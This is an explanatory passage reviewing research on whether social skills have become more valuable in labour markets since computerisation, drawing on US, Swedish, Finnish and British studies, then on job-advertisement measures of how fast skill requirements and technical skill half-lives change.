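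The second part of the prediction held. The gain from moving into routine work was about 0.25 percentage points smaller for each additional standard deviation of social skill. At that rate, someone with an average test score would need social skills more than five standard deviations above average for the gain to disappear. The model is therefore right that people with stronger social skills do relatively worse from the move, but wrong to predict a loss for almost everyone.

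Deming had warned that the size of this effect is hard to interpret. If workers can move freely, wages should adjust until the last person to switch is indifferent between the two kinds of job. A worker's pay also depends on colleagues' skills. These points could explain a small or missing gain from leaving routine work, but not a loss. The loss may partly reflect the routineness score, which rates computer scientists as much more routine than an older government classification did. If well-paid technical jobs count as routine, moving into routine work will appear to raise pay.

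A separate problem is that Deming appears to overstate the wage gain from social occupations tenfold. He writes that workers who moved to an occupation ten percentiles more social earned about 3.9 per cent more, or 8.9 per cent more if their social skills were one standard deviation above average. The coefficient in the table is 0.0039 on a scale from 0 to 10, and the appendix confirms that one unit is ten percentiles. The gains are therefore about 0.4 and 0.9 per cent, and a gain of 3.9 per cent would require a move from the bottom of the scale to the top. Later in the article, when Deming compares the two generations, he correctly reads a coefficient of 0.0210 on the same scale as 2.1 per cent.

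The correction does not change the direction of the result or affect the comparison between generations. But in the NLSY79, the wage gain from moving into jobs that require more social skills was very small, even for sociable people.

When the wage equation included both how social and how routine an occupation was, being ten percentiles more social was associated with about 1.8 per cent higher pay, and being ten percentiles more routine with about 2.1 per cent higher pay. Sociable workers still gained more than others from moving into social jobs, but their gains were almost no longer related to how routine the job was. Deming concludes that the social intensity of a job better predicts where social skills pay. That is true, but it offers limited support for the mechanism. The model explains the value of social skills by the variety of the work, whereas social intensity measures how much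 social skill a job requires, and under almost any theory a job should reward the skills it requires.

### Do socially skilled people make teams better?

Wages are indirect evidence of what someone contributes. Psychologists have measured team output directly, and have measured social skill with a test instead of self-reports. The Reading the Mind in the Eyes test shows people photographs of faces cropped to the eyes and asks them to pick which of four words describes the emotion in each. Its designers meant it to help diagnose autism, but it also detects differences among people without a diagnosis.

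Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, put 699 people into 192 groups of two to five. The groups solved visual puzzles, brainstormed and negotiated over scarce resources, among other tasks. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, and a single factor accounted for more than 40 per cent of the variation in their scores. A group's score on this factor correlated at 0.26 with its members' average result on the eyes test, but at only 0.15 with their average intelligence. Groups in which a few people did most of the talking tended to score lower on the factor.

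The two correlations are too close to rank confidently, and a correlation of 0.26 accounts for only about 7 per cent of the variation between groups. Each person also worked in only one group, so the study cannot separate each person's contribution from how well that particular group got on.

Weidmann and Deming (2021), in *Team Players*, avoided this problem by moving people between groups. They first tested individuals on remembering words, images and stories, solving pattern puzzles, and finding the highest value of an unknown mathematical function. They then randomly assigned each person to up to four teams of three, which did versions of the same tasks. They predicted each team's performance from its members' individual scores, and called someone a "team player" if that person's teams consistently did better than predicted. A chess grandmaster who improved a chess team only by playing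 well would not count, because the prediction already accounts for individual skill.

Using data from 255 people and 343 teams, Weidmann and Deming estimated that someone one standard deviation better as a team player raised a team's performance by 0.13 standard deviations, about 65 per cent of the effect of being one standard deviation better at the task itself. If team players did not exist, random assignment would produce an estimate this large less than 3 per cent of the time. The main risk is that the individual tests are imperfect, so the team-player score may still include some ability at the task itself, but the effect remained positive after several different adjustments for this.

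In this experiment, people who were better at reading others' emotions, as measured by the eyes test, tended to be better team players, with a correlation of 0.16. Intelligence and extroversion had almost no correlation with being a team player once task skills were accounted for. The extroversion result matters for the wage evidence because the youth surveys relied so heavily on that trait, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a weak link.

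Weidmann and Deming also report that social skills predict team performance about as well as IQ does. Their evidence comes from a fourth task, a code-breaking puzzle that only 85 teams attempted. The estimates were 0.21 for a composite of eyes-test and team-player scores and 0.22 for average IQ, but each has a standard error of 0.11. The check they had planned in advance, which used the team-player score alone, gave an estimate of 0.15 that was not statistically significant.

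The experiment provides little evidence that social skills are valuable because they help people trade tasks. In the memory task, team members could look at words, images or stories, and the researchers knew from individual tests who was best at each. Trading tasks well would have meant matching people to their strengths, but teams with more social skill were no better at this. Weidmann and Deming also found no sign that cognitive and social skills were complements. They caution that good matching made only a modest difference to scores, so the experiment could easily have missed such an effect, and that a short laboratory task requires much less coordination than a real project.

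The evidence suggests instead that good team players increase their team's effort. Some teams submitted their answers to the pattern puzzles with more than 15 seconds to spare, and these teams tended to do worse. Teams with a strong team player rushed 5 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for other teams. In the memory task, people remembered more when their teammates had done well on the eyes test, even though those teammates had studied different material and could not supply the answers. Participants received a fixed payment however well they did, so encouragement from a colleague may have mattered more than it would in a job with bonuses or the threat of dismissal.

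Social skill can therefore raise a team's output without improving the division of labour. If its main benefit is that colleagues try harder, it is less obvious why computers would have made it more valuable. Computers would have to increase the amount of teamwork, or the number of jobs in which effort is hard to supervise.

### Other explanations for the rise

Social occupations may have grown because the economy shifted towards services. David Autor and David Dorn argue that computers replaced production work but not personal services, so less-educated workers moved into jobs such as caring and cleaning. Deming objects that this does not explain the growth of social jobs at the top of the pay scale. His estimates for pay within industries also include a score for how much an occupation involves helping and caring for people. Occupations with a high service score tended to end the period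 with slightly lower pay than otherwise similar ones, while the positive association between social skill and pay remained. His estimates for employment rule out the shift to services less clearly as an explanation.

Trade is harder to rule out as an explanation. Import competition from China mainly affected manufacturing and less-skilled workers, so it cannot account for the slow growth of technical professions. Offshoring could affect those professions, because companies can send abroad work that they can specify in writing. Lindsay Oldenski found that multinational firms tend to keep work involving complex internal communication in their home country, which would by itself raise the share of social jobs there. Deming's main reply is that labour's share of companies' income also fell in China and India, where offshored work might have raised it. He concludes that trade, offshoring and the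 growth of services explain part of the pattern, but he does not estimate how much.

Firms may also have adopted teamwork because managers copied successful competitors. In Deming's account, computers raise the value of social skills by leading firms to reorganise, so evidence that team-based firms want sociable workers supports both explanations. The valve manufacturers that automated were more likely to adopt teams, which suggests a link with technology, but well-managed firms may be quicker to adopt any useful idea.

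Alan Krueger and David Schkade proposed that gregarious people choose sociable jobs because they enjoy them. This would produce the same sorting as Deming's model without skill playing a part. But if people wanted these jobs for enjoyment, employers could fill them at lower wages, and a worker who moved into one should take a pay cut. Deming found a gain instead. The gain was 0.4 per cent for ten percentiles, which is much weaker evidence against their explanation than the 3.9 per cent given in his text, and workers may still have accepted less than their skills were worth. Taste explains the change over time less convincingly, because pay in social occupations rose along with employment.

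Deming himself offered perhaps the most serious alternative in a 2021 working paper. He argued that when machines take over routine tasks, the tasks left to people require open-ended decisions, and he documented growing demand for decision-making. Managers, lawyers and nurses make such decisions all day, so much of the growth in social occupations could equally be growth in jobs that need judgement. This reading fits a result from NLSY79, where the gain from moving to an occupation ten percentiles more social was about 1.1 percentage points larger for each standard deviation of cognitive skill, but only 0.5 points larger for each standard deviation of social skill. Noise in the social skill score may explain some of that difference.

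Judgement cannot be the whole explanation, because sociable people earned more than others with the same test scores, and people who read emotions well improved their teams' performance. The judgement and social-skill accounts could both be true, since both begin with computers taking over routine work. To tell them apart, researchers would need a survey that tests the same workers on decision-making and social skill and then follows their pay.

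## Does the finding hold in other countries, for other workers and since 2012?

Deming's comparison of two American generations relies on a few questions about how outgoing people are, and the questions changed between the surveys. Sweden and Finland have better records because their armed forces assessed most young men in the same way for decades, and researchers can link the scores to the men's pay about twenty years later.

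### Sweden: a psychologist's grade

At 18 or 19, Swedish men took a cognitive test and had a 25-minute interview with a psychologist, who graded them from 1 to 9. In *The rising return to non-cognitive skill*, Edin, Fredriksson and colleagues (2018) matched both scores to the wages of men aged 38 to 42. For each year from 1992 to 2013, they estimated the wage return to each score while holding the other constant. In the private sector, the wage gain associated with an interview grade one standard deviation higher doubled from about 7 to about 14 per cent, with most of the rise in the late 1990s.

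Unlike Deming's estimates, these figures are corrected for noise in the grade. Without the correction, the return would have risen from roughly 5 to 10 per cent, still a much larger increase than Deming found.

The grade covers other noncognitive skills as well as social skills. Psychologists looked for social maturity, perseverance, the drive to act without outside pressure, and tolerance of stress. One explicit aim was to identify men who could not function in a group, and the published version, *The Rising Return to Noncognitive Skill* (2022), calls the grade a measure of teamwork and leadership. But a man could also raise his grade by being persistent or calm, so the wage data cannot show which of these skills gained value.

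In the Swedish records, the return rose by 5.2 percentage points between 1995 and 2010. About half of that rise disappeared when Edin and colleagues compared only men in the same detailed occupation, so much of the growing reward came from getting into better-paid occupations. The rest arose between men doing the same kind of job. Over the whole period, the return grew most among the best-paid tenth of workers.

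Demand seems to have driven the change. Men whose interview grades were high relative to their test scores increasingly moved into abstract and nonroutine occupations, and the relative return to the interview grade rose most in those occupations. A growing supply of such men would have lowered their relative pay there.

Edin and colleagues also tested whether offshoring contributed. When an industry's imports of parts and materials grew quickly, the return to the interview grade, relative to cognitive skill, rose more in jobs that firms could move abroad. Investment in information technology had a similar effect. Both computers and offshoring therefore appear to have contributed to the rise, although the offshoring test covers only manufacturing.

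The results are less helpful in separating social skill from judgement. The estimates by occupation imply that the return to the interview grade rose about 4.2 points more in the most social occupation than in the least social one, and about 4.5 points more in the most abstract occupation than in the least abstract one. The return to cognitive skill also rose more in social occupations, by 3.2 points, so pay in these jobs came to depend more on reasoning as well as on whatever the psychologists were grading.

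### Finland: sociability and energy

In *Evolving Returns to Personality*, Ramin Izadi and Joonas Tuhkuri compared the annual earnings of about 479,000 Finnish men at ages 36 to 39. As conscripts, the men had answered 218 yes-or-no statements about themselves, usually in their second week of service. Izadi and Tuhkuri averaged the scores for sociability and energy to measure extroversion, and combined those for dutifulness, deliberation and striving for achievement to measure conscientiousness.

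In Finland, the return to extroversion rose from 2.5 to 7.5 log points between 2001 and 2015, while the return to conscientiousness stayed at about 5 (a log point is roughly one per cent). In the American data, the return to noncognitive skills rose as much as the return to social skills, but that rise is hard to interpret because the surveys measured different noncognitive traits. The Finnish results are easier to interpret because the test stayed the same.

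Extroversion is a narrower trait than the one the Swedish psychologists graded, but the Finnish test measures it much better than Deming's two questions do. The test has 33 statements on sociability alone, such as "I easily make new friends". Like Deming's questions, these statements measure whether a man enjoys company and how he sees himself, not his social skills. The scores are also a poor measure of how agreeable he is. The Finnish study is therefore strong evidence that outgoing men gained, but weaker evidence that men who work well with others did.

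Most of the gain came from having a job at all. A one-standard-deviation increase in extroversion raised the chance of steady employment by 0.5 percentage points in 2001 and 2.5 points in 2015. The American increase in full-time work was similar in size. In Finland, the link between these skills and employment strengthened temporarily during the 2009 recession, but the link for extroversion trended upward over the whole period, so it is less likely that the recession alone produced the American result.

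Among men who already had steady work, the return rose only modestly. The largest gains went to men who were outgoing but had low cognitive scores. Average earnings grew by 33 per cent for men in the top third for extroversion and the bottom third for cognitive skill, compared with 19 per cent for men in the bottom third on both. Among men with high cognitive scores, extroversion made almost no difference to earnings growth.

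The Finnish pattern appears to be the reverse of the Swedish one, in which the best-paid gained most, partly because the Finnish data begin in 2001, after the large increase at the top of the Swedish distribution. Izadi and Tuhkuri point out that after 2001 the Swedish increase also came mainly from lower earners. The two countries still differ on employment, because the link between the interview grade and having a job showed no lasting increase in Sweden.

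In both Finland and Sweden, the comparison with cognitive skill depends on how researchers treat education. Extroverted Finns spent slightly less time in education than others, while men with high cognitive scores spent much more. Among Finnish men with the same years of education, the return to extroversion in 2015 was about 9 log points, higher than the return to cognitive skill. The Swedish interview grade also had a higher return than the cognitive test among similarly educated men. But holding education constant removes the part of the cognitive return that comes from getting a degree, so these comparisons do not show that sociability is worth more overall.

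The cause of the Finnish rise is unclear. When Izadi and Tuhkuri compared men within the same industry, firm or occupation, most of the increase remained, which is evidence against a simple shift towards service work as the explanation. However, this check covers only men in work after 2004, and the total increase among them was just 1.4 log points. New service jobs could still have helped outgoing men who would otherwise have been unemployed. In *Extroversion has become more valued in the labour market*, a summary from VATT, the Finnish research institute where he works, Izadi offers service jobs and teamwork as possible explanations but calls the root cause an open question.

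### Did workers without a degree gain?

In the United States, more educated workers seem to have gained most. Kim and Kwon compared men aged 23 to 33 in the two youth surveys. Among the college-educated, the return to social skill rose from 1.2 per cent in the older generation to 7.5 per cent in the younger. Among those with a high school education, it barely changed, from 2.6 to 2.4 per cent. The difference between these changes is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

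Kim and Kwon also repeated the comparison using the matching personality questions that the older generation answered in 2014. The rise for college-educated men shrank from 6.3 to 4.3 points, and there was still no rise for the others. About a third of the original increase may have come from the change in questions, although the older men answered the matching ones only in middle age.

It is also unclear whom Kim and Kwon count as college-educated. They describe the group as holding at least a bachelor's degree, but it makes up about 41 per cent of the observations in the comparison, while only 22 to 26 per cent of their full sample have such a degree. The group probably includes men who attended college without graduating. The difference by education may still be real, but it is not a precise estimate for graduates.

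These results seem to conflict with those from Finland, where men with low cognitive scores gained most. One reason may be that Kim and Kwon's breakdown by education covers hourly wages, which exist only for people with jobs. If sociability increasingly helped less educated Americans find work, as it did in Finland, the wage estimates would not show it.

British evidence shows that people with few qualifications can benefit from working in jobs where social skills are important. Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues (2024), in *Social Skills and the Individual Wage Growth of Less Educated Workers*, followed 39,442 workers aged 19 to 39 between 2003 and 2018. None had qualifications above A-levels or their vocational equivalent. The researchers used O*NET to rank occupations by the importance of social skills, and compared the top third with the rest.

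Workers in the most social occupations earned about 5 per cent more than otherwise similar workers when they joined a firm, and the gap widened by nearly half a percentage point a year at first. It then widened more slowly, so ten years in the same firm added about 3 per cent in total. This gain is modest, but pay hardly grows with experience in many of the other jobs open to these workers.

Aghion and colleagues attribute this growth to employers gradually learning about workers' social skills. Employers can judge a recruit's cognitive skill partly from certificates, but nobody can certify that the recruit will get on with colleagues. Firms find this out over time, then pay more to keep the people who do. As this explanation predicts, workers left social jobs sooner, and wages grew faster in firms with more highly educated colleagues, whom a capable assistant can make more productive.

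Because of the early departures, the estimate also describes only people who stayed. Someone who enters a social job and proves unsuited to it may gain nothing. *Wage Growth of Less Educated Workers* (2026), a revised version of the paper, reports the wage progression for "a significant fraction" of less educated workers. The researchers' occupation score includes teamwork and listening, but also responsibility for results and the consequences of mistakes, so some of the extra pay may be for responsibility.

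The British and American findings can both be true. Aghion and colleagues measured how pay grows during a worker's time at a firm, while Kim and Kwon measured how the return to social skills changed between generations. Social skills may have been worth something to less educated workers all along without becoming more valuable. This is consistent with the American return for high school graduates, which was positive and almost unchanged.

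### Women and high-paid social jobs

The Swedish and Finnish studies and Kim and Kwon's comparison cover only men. The best evidence on how women fared comes from the occupations they entered. Cortes, Jaimovich and Siu found in *The "End of Men" and Rise of Women* that college-educated American men became less likely to hold high-paid cognitive jobs, while college-educated women became more likely to. This happened even though the number of educated women grew much faster than the number of educated men, which should have made such jobs harder for women to get.

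The researchers attribute part of this shift to the growing importance of social skills within high-paid occupations. In a later article, *The Growing Importance of Social Tasks in High-Paying Occupations* (2023), they report that social tasks have become more important in higher-paying occupations relative to lower-paying ones since 1980, and conclude that this explains an important part of women's movement into better-paid jobs. Deming could not measure whether jobs themselves had become more social because he used fixed scores from 1998.

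The explanation depends on women having, on average, a comparative advantage in social tasks. Less discrimination or changes in what women studied could also have brought them into these occupations. Cortes and colleagues' evidence makes it plausible that growing demand for social skills contributed, but it does not measure how much an individual woman's pay rises with her social skills.

### Technical jobs after 2012

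Deming's data on occupations end in 2012, when technical work had been stagnant for a decade, but technical work then recovered strongly. Deming, Ong and Summers (2024) found in *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market* that the STEM share of US employment rose from 6.5 per cent in 2010 to nearly 10 per cent in 2024. Computer occupations, such as software developer, accounted for about 60 per cent of the growth. The rise was especially fast after 2017, and most of it came before generative AI was in wide use.

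Technical jobs declined in the 2000s but have since recovered, which contradicts one half of the popular story. The recovery fits Beaudry, Green and Sand's explanation that the slump followed a boom and bust in information technology. Investment in software and information-processing equipment peaked at nearly 4.5 per cent of US output in 2000, fell sharply, and has since climbed back above 4 per cent.

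The finding that jobs requiring social skills were growing still held for professional work. Employment in management, business, education and health care continued to grow, and the United States had four million more managers in 2023 than in 2013, although some of these may be office supervisors with a new title. Much of the growth in management and business was in jobs that combine technical knowledge with dealing with people, such as science and engineering manager or management analyst, so social and technical work were growing together.

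Lower-paid jobs that require social skill fared worse. Kim and Kwon give sales as an example of a job that requires much social skill but little maths. Retail sales jobs fell from 7.5 to 5.7 per cent of employment between 2013 and 2023, a loss of 850,000 jobs, as shopping moved online. Jobs in food service, cleaning and personal care stopped growing in the early 2010s, after growing rapidly in the previous decade. Deming and colleagues attribute that slowdown mainly to rising wages at the bottom of the labour market, which made these workers more expensive to hire.

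Secretaries and other front-office staff fell from 5.8 per cent of US jobs in 1990 to 2.2 per cent in 2024. Deming and colleagues say the purpose of this work is to reduce problems of communication and coordination. Software can make coordination easier, just as social skills do in Deming's model. An occupation that involves dealing with people all day can still shrink if its main function is to pass on information or arrange a transaction.

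The pandemic makes some of these trends hard to project. The mix of occupations changed slowly by historical standards between 1990 and 2017, then quickly after 2019. Food service and personal care, for instance, lost many jobs in 2020 and had recovered only some of them by 2024. Deming and colleagues also found that social professional work kept growing, but they counted jobs and did not estimate the return to social skill, so their figures can't establish whether sociable workers' wage advantage kept growing too.

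### Which results depend on the measure?

The table shows Deming's estimates for the two American generations alongside the Nordic ones. The sizes of the estimates are not directly comparable, because the traits and the measures of pay differ and only the Swedish figures are corrected for noise.

| | United States | Sweden | Finland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trait | Outgoingness, from two self-ratings | Psychologist's grade | Self-reported sociability and energy |
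| Workers | Men and women aged 25–33 | Men aged 38–42 | Men aged 36–39 |
| Measure of pay | Hourly wage | Full-time monthly wage | Annual earnings |
| Period | Mainly late 1980s and early 1990s to 2004–2012 | 1995 to 2010 | 2001 to 2015 |
| Change in return to the trait | +1.7 points | +5.2 points | +5 log points |
| Change in return to cognitive skill | −5.2 points | +1.6 points | −5 log points |
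| Change in extra reward for having both | No clear change | No clear change | Stayed near zero |

In all three countries, the return to the social or personality measure rose relative to the return to cognitive skill, so the result does not depend on a single test or on American conditions. In Sweden, too, the return to cognitive skill fell after 2000, though modestly and after a rise in the 1990s. Hellerstein and colleagues' objection about the changing spread of test scores is weaker for the Nordic data, because the researchers rescaled the scores within each birth year and because the Swedish results hardly changed when Edin and colleagues let the spread vary.

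The evidence that cognitive and social skills increasingly complement each other is much weaker. Swedish men earned extra for scoring well on both the test and the interview, but the extra was about the same in 2010 as in 1995. In Finland, the additional reward for combining cognitive skill with a broad set of noncognitive traits fell from 5 to 2.5 log points. The claim that employers increasingly want both skills in one person therefore rests mainly on American evidence, including the growth of occupations that require both.

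It is also unclear how well these measures capture social skills. Only the Swedish grade included someone else's judgement of how a man would function in a group, and it covered much else. The American and Finnish scores measure extroversion, which was almost uncorrelated with being a good team player in Weidmann and Deming's experiment. Outgoing people may also hear about more vacancies, interview better or adapt more readily when a job disappears. By their late thirties, Finnish men who were one standard deviation more extroverted than average had worked about five months longer, mostly because they had spent less time studying, but also because they had spent less time without a job.

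## How fast do the skills that employers ask for change?

Deming and Noray used job advertisements to measure how quickly employers stop asking for some skills and start asking for others. They then estimated how much workers lose when their technical skills become outdated.

Deming and Noray's sample contains 22.7 million job advertisements, about a fifth from 2007 and the rest from 2019. They left out advertisements that did not name the employer. Some of the 15,003 skills in the data are as vague as "problem-solving" and others are as specific as drawing blood.

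### New skills and old ones

Deming and Noray call a skill new if it appeared at least 1,000 times in the 2019 advertisements and was absent or 20 times rarer in 2007. They call a skill old if it appeared at least 1,000 times in 2007 and had vanished or fallen to a fifth of its earlier frequency by 2019. They say that these thresholds are arbitrary but that other choices give similar results.

Specific software accounts for about a third of the turnover in skills. Obsolete software included Adobe Flash, once the standard tool for web animation, and the Solaris operating system. Python and R were among the fastest-growing software requirements. Both programming languages date from the early 1990s, so demand for a skill can surge long after the technology is invented. Among other skills, employers asked more often for digital marketing and less often for print advertising.

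Deming and Noray compared job advertisements from the same employer for the same occupation in the same city, adjusting for the number of skills listed and the education and experience required. They found that about 29 per cent of the advertisements in 2019 asked for at least one new skill. The share was 47 per cent in computing and mathematics, but under 20 per cent in education, law and social services.

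This comparison depends on employers that advertised the same job in both years, so firms founded after 2007 hardly affect it. In *Bridging Skill Gaps for the Future*, a staff paper from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), Jaumotte, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that young and innovative firms drive much of the demand for new skills. The 29 per cent figure may therefore be too low for the labour market as a whole.

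Fewer advertisements listed skills that later disappeared. About 16 per cent of 2007 advertisements for computing and mathematics jobs included a skill that was obsolete by 2019. An advertisement with ten required skills counts towards this share even if only one became obsolete.

Part of the gap between 47 and 16 per cent may come from the thresholds. The 2019 sample is about four times as large as the 2007 sample, and it is unclear from the article whether the thresholds apply to the number of mentions or to the share of advertisements. If they apply to the number, the share of advertisements mentioning a skill had to rise only fivefold for the skill to count as new, but had to fall to a twentieth for it to count as old.

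### The rate of skill change

Counting new and old skills ignores smaller shifts, such as a requirement that goes from a tenth of advertisements to a third. Deming and Noray therefore also calculated a score for each occupation:

rate of skill change = Σ | share of advertisements listing the skill in 2019 − share in 2007 |

The sum runs over every skill that employers mentioned for that occupation in either year. The vertical bars mean that a fall counts as much as a rise. Here is an invented occupation with three skills:

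| Skill | 2007 | 2019 | Absolute change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| JavaScript | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Teamwork | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.45 |

The totals in the first two columns are the average number of skills per advertisement, which rose from 1 to 1.25. Deming and Noray correct for this growth by multiplying the score by the ratio of skills listed in 2007 to skills listed in 2019. The ratio here is 1 / 1.25, or 0.8, so the final score is 1.16.

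The correction is incomplete. If all three shares had risen by a quarter, the mix of skills would be the same, but the score would still be 0.25 × 0.8, or 0.20. This matters because employers did ask for more skills between 2007 and 2019. The share of advertisements asking for at least one social skill rose from 57 to 68 per cent, and the share asking for a cognitive skill from 46 to 54 per cent.

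The average score across real occupations is 3.01. If advertisements had stayed the same length, a typical one would have dropped about one and a half of its nine skills and added the same number. The score measures change over 12 years by comparing only 2007 with 2019, so it misses any tool that arrived and disappeared in between. Judging whether change was speeding up requires data from other decades.

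### Which occupations changed most?

*Online Appendix for "Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and STEM Careers"* (Deming, 2020) gives scores for several hundred occupations, including these:

| Occupation | Rate of skill change, 2007–2019 |
|---|---|
| Web developers | 6.29 |
| Software developers (applications) | 5.00 |
| Veterinarians | 4.58 |
| Marketing managers | 4.56 |
| Mechanical engineers | 3.78 |
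| Accountants and auditors | 3.72 |
| General secretaries | 3.53 |
| Lawyers | 2.54 |
| Registered nurses | 2.40 |
| Surgeons | 1.52 |
| Hand packers | 1.50 |
| Elementary school teachers | 1.43 |
| Bus drivers | 1.03 |

Computing jobs are at the top of the list, but technical jobs do not always rank above social ones. Marketing managers deal with people all day, and their requirements changed faster than those of mechanical engineers. Teachers and nurses also need strong social skills, but their scores for change are low.

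In computing, mathematics, engineering and architecture, about 41 per cent of 2019 advertisements asked for a new skill, whether the employer wanted a beginner or someone with at least 12 years' experience. In other occupations, the share was 29 per cent for beginners and 24 per cent for jobs requiring four or more years' experience. A programmer who graduated in 2007 and looked for a new job in 2019 would often have faced requirements that hardly existed at graduation. People who stayed with one employer may have had an easier time, but advertisements don't show what firms expect of existing staff.

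### What advertisements leave out

The low scores for health care and education may understate how much skills in these fields changed. Judged by job advertisements, surgery changed as little as packing boxes by hand, which is hard to believe. Deming and Noray point out that training in licensed professions can change without any change in the advertisements. If medical schools start teaching a new technique, hospitals need not ask for it, because they know that recent graduates have learned it. The researchers' main results on earnings remain when they leave out health care and education.

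Changes in wording cause the opposite error. If employers stop writing "teamwork" and start writing "collaboration", the formula records one skill lost and another gained. Deming and Noray group similar phrases together in some of their analysis, but the occupation scores treat each listed skill separately. Software names are less prone to this problem because they refer to specific products. The software requirements that grew fastest in job advertisements also closely matched the tools programmers increasingly asked about on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site.

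Employers also stop listing skills that they take for granted, so a skill that disappears from advertisements is not necessarily obsolete. *Old skills, new skills* (Costa, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applied Deming and Noray's method to British advertisements from September 2016 and September 2022. The declining requirements included navigating the web and downloading data from the internet, which office workers still do every day. They also included the programming language PHP and the web standard HTML5, although Costa and colleagues note that both remain widely used.

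The state of the economy also affects job advertisements, because employers can be choosier when many people want each job, even if the work is the same. *No Longer Qualified?*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, found that US employers' skill requirements rose quickly during the recession that began in December 2007. The increase was temporary in middle-skill occupations. The two years that Deming and Noray compared both came late in an economic expansion, which reduces the effect of the economy on their results.

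The sample of advertisements also changed, and was much larger in 2019. The 29 per cent figure guards against this by comparing the same employers, but the occupation scores use all advertisements for an occupation, so some of the measured change in those scores may come from different employers advertising online.

### Many small steps or a few large ones?

Deming and Noray's formula treats all skills as equally different from one another. A programmer who swaps one language for a similar one adds as much to the score as a factory worker who has to learn programming from scratch. Tong, Wu and Evans (2025), in *Lower-skilled occupations face greater upskilling pressure in U.S. job ads*, tried to measure how much the new skills differ from the old ones.

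Tong and colleagues used 167 million US advertisements from 2010 to 2018, from the same firm that supplied Deming and Noray. A machine-learning model turned each of about 15,000 skills into a list of 200 numbers, giving similar numbers to skills that tend to appear in the same advertisements. For 2010 and for 2018, they averaged the numbers for each occupation's core skills, meaning the 5 per cent that its advertisements mentioned most often. They treated the two averages as directions in space and defined skill change as one minus the cosine of the angle between them, so a score of zero means that the direction did not change.

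By Deming and Noray's method, computer programmers scored 7.5 and food batchmakers, who mix food in bulk, scored 2.7. The order reversed when Tong and colleagues took into account how far new requirements were from workers' existing skills, with batchmakers scoring 0.082 and programmers 0.017. Programmers had many more new requirements, but these were close to what they already knew.

Across 721 occupations, those with fewer core skills changed much more (correlation −0.66). Change was only weakly correlated with pay (−0.13) and required education (−0.18), so the result mostly concerns jobs with short lists of requirements rather than badly paid ones. Short lists could produce this result arithmetically, because replacing one skill out of five moves an average further than replacing one out of fifty. Tong and colleagues checked this by looking only at each occupation's largest steps, and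 the less skilled jobs still changed more. But the ranking reversed when they grouped similar skills into clusters and applied a version of the original formula.

Their distances are based on which skills employers list together, so they don't measure how long a skill takes to learn. In their example, employers ask food batchmakers for database administration for the first time, which is a strange requirement for someone who mixes ingredients. A few mislabelled advertisements could have a large effect in an occupation with so few listed skills. The comparison also starts in 2010, when unemployment was high and employers could be unusually demanding.

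Both rankings can be right because they measure different things. Technical workers seem to face new requirements more often, while workers in jobs with few listed skills may have more to learn when employers add one. For programmers, the number of skills replaced probably overstates how much of their knowledge is obsolete.

### Newer counts from Britain, Europe and the IMF

Costa and colleagues used looser definitions than Deming and Noray, calling a skill new if employers mentioned it at least three times as often in 2022 as in 2016. Even so, only 8 per cent of the 2022 advertisements asked for a new information technology skill. Requirements changed quickly for IT directors and cybersecurity staff, and slowly for teachers and carpenters. Most of the turnover came from skills that at least a fifth of an occupation's advertisements had already mentioned in 2016, so much of what the formula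 measures is changes in how often employers mention familiar skills.

Jaumotte and colleagues at the IMF counted a skill as new if, of all the US job advertisements that listed it between 2010 and 2024, less than 1 per cent appeared in 2010 or 2011. About one advertisement in ten asks for a new skill in the United States, Britain, Germany and Denmark, and about one in twenty in Brazil and South Africa. More than half of the new skills are in information technology. The researchers warn that advertisements understate demand for new skills in countries where firms train long-serving staff instead of hiring.

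A much higher figure comes from Lightcast's *Speed of Skill Change* (2025), which reports that the average US job saw turnover in nearly a third of its skills between 2021 and 2024. Lightcast, formerly Burning Glass Technologies, supplied the data for most of the studies described here, but it sells job-advertisement data and so has a commercial interest in showing that skills change quickly. Comparing its figure with Deming and Noray's 29 per cent over twelve years does not show that change has accelerated, because Lightcast's is a share of skills, while Deming and Noray's is a share of advertisements with at least one new skill.

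Technical work also changed most in Europe when researchers counted skills without considering how different they were from one another. *When jobs change* (2026), an article in the *British Journal of Industrial Relations*, used about 70 million job advertisements from the European Union, Norway and the United Kingdom. It found that skill requirements changed most in STEM occupations and least in lower-skilled manual jobs between 2019 and 2023.

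Redmond, Brosnan and Kelly (2024), in *COMPARE I*, studied the same years with a formula closely related to Deming and Noray's. They counted only "hard skills", meaning technical abilities and knowledge, so their scores don't measure changes in demand for social skills. The number of advertisements collected from Denmark rose from about 52,000 in 2019 to 587,000 in 2023, and they attribute such jumps partly to Lightcast covering more websites.

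Both European studies linked the advertisements to a survey of employees. People in occupations with faster-changing requirements were more likely to report that they lacked skills their job needed. This is some evidence that the scores reflect changes in the work itself, not just in how employers describe it.

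## Is the half-life of technical skills getting shorter?

Job advertisements show that employers replace some requirements quickly, particularly in computing, but the best long-run measurement shows the pace of change in technical work rising and then falling. Commentators often claim that the half-life of a technical skill, the time in which it loses half its value, has fallen to five years, or to two and a half, and is still falling. A single figure cannot show a decline, which requires figures from at least two periods. Most of the figures cited are estimates by unnamed experts or have no traceable source, and the 2.5-year figure dates from the 1980s.

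### The arithmetic of a half-life

The term comes from physics, where a constant share of a radioactive substance decays in each period. If a skill loses a constant share d of its remaining value each year, a share (1 − d) is left after one year and (1 − d)^t after t years. Setting this equal to one half and solving for t gives

half-life = ln 2 / −ln(1 − d)

| Value lost each year | Half-life | Value left after 12 years |
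|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13.5 years | 54% |
| 10% | 6.6 years | 28% |
| 13% | 5.0 years | 19% |
| 24% | 2.5 years | 4% |

A half-life of 2.5 years is an extreme claim. It implies that programmers who learned nothing new would keep a sixteenth of the value of their original skills after ten years, and less than half of one per cent after twenty.

The formula also assumes that everything a worker knows loses value at the same rate. Suppose half the value of a programmer's knowledge lies in particular tools, with a half-life of two years, and half in general principles, with a half-life of 40 years. About half of the value is gone after six and a half years. If the value kept halving at that rate, only a quarter would be left after 13 years. Instead, about 40 per cent is left, because almost all the remaining value lies in principles, and the total does not fall to a quarter until year 40. A half-life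 estimated from the first few years after graduation can therefore greatly exaggerate how much people lose over a career.

### Estimates from the 1960s to the 1980s

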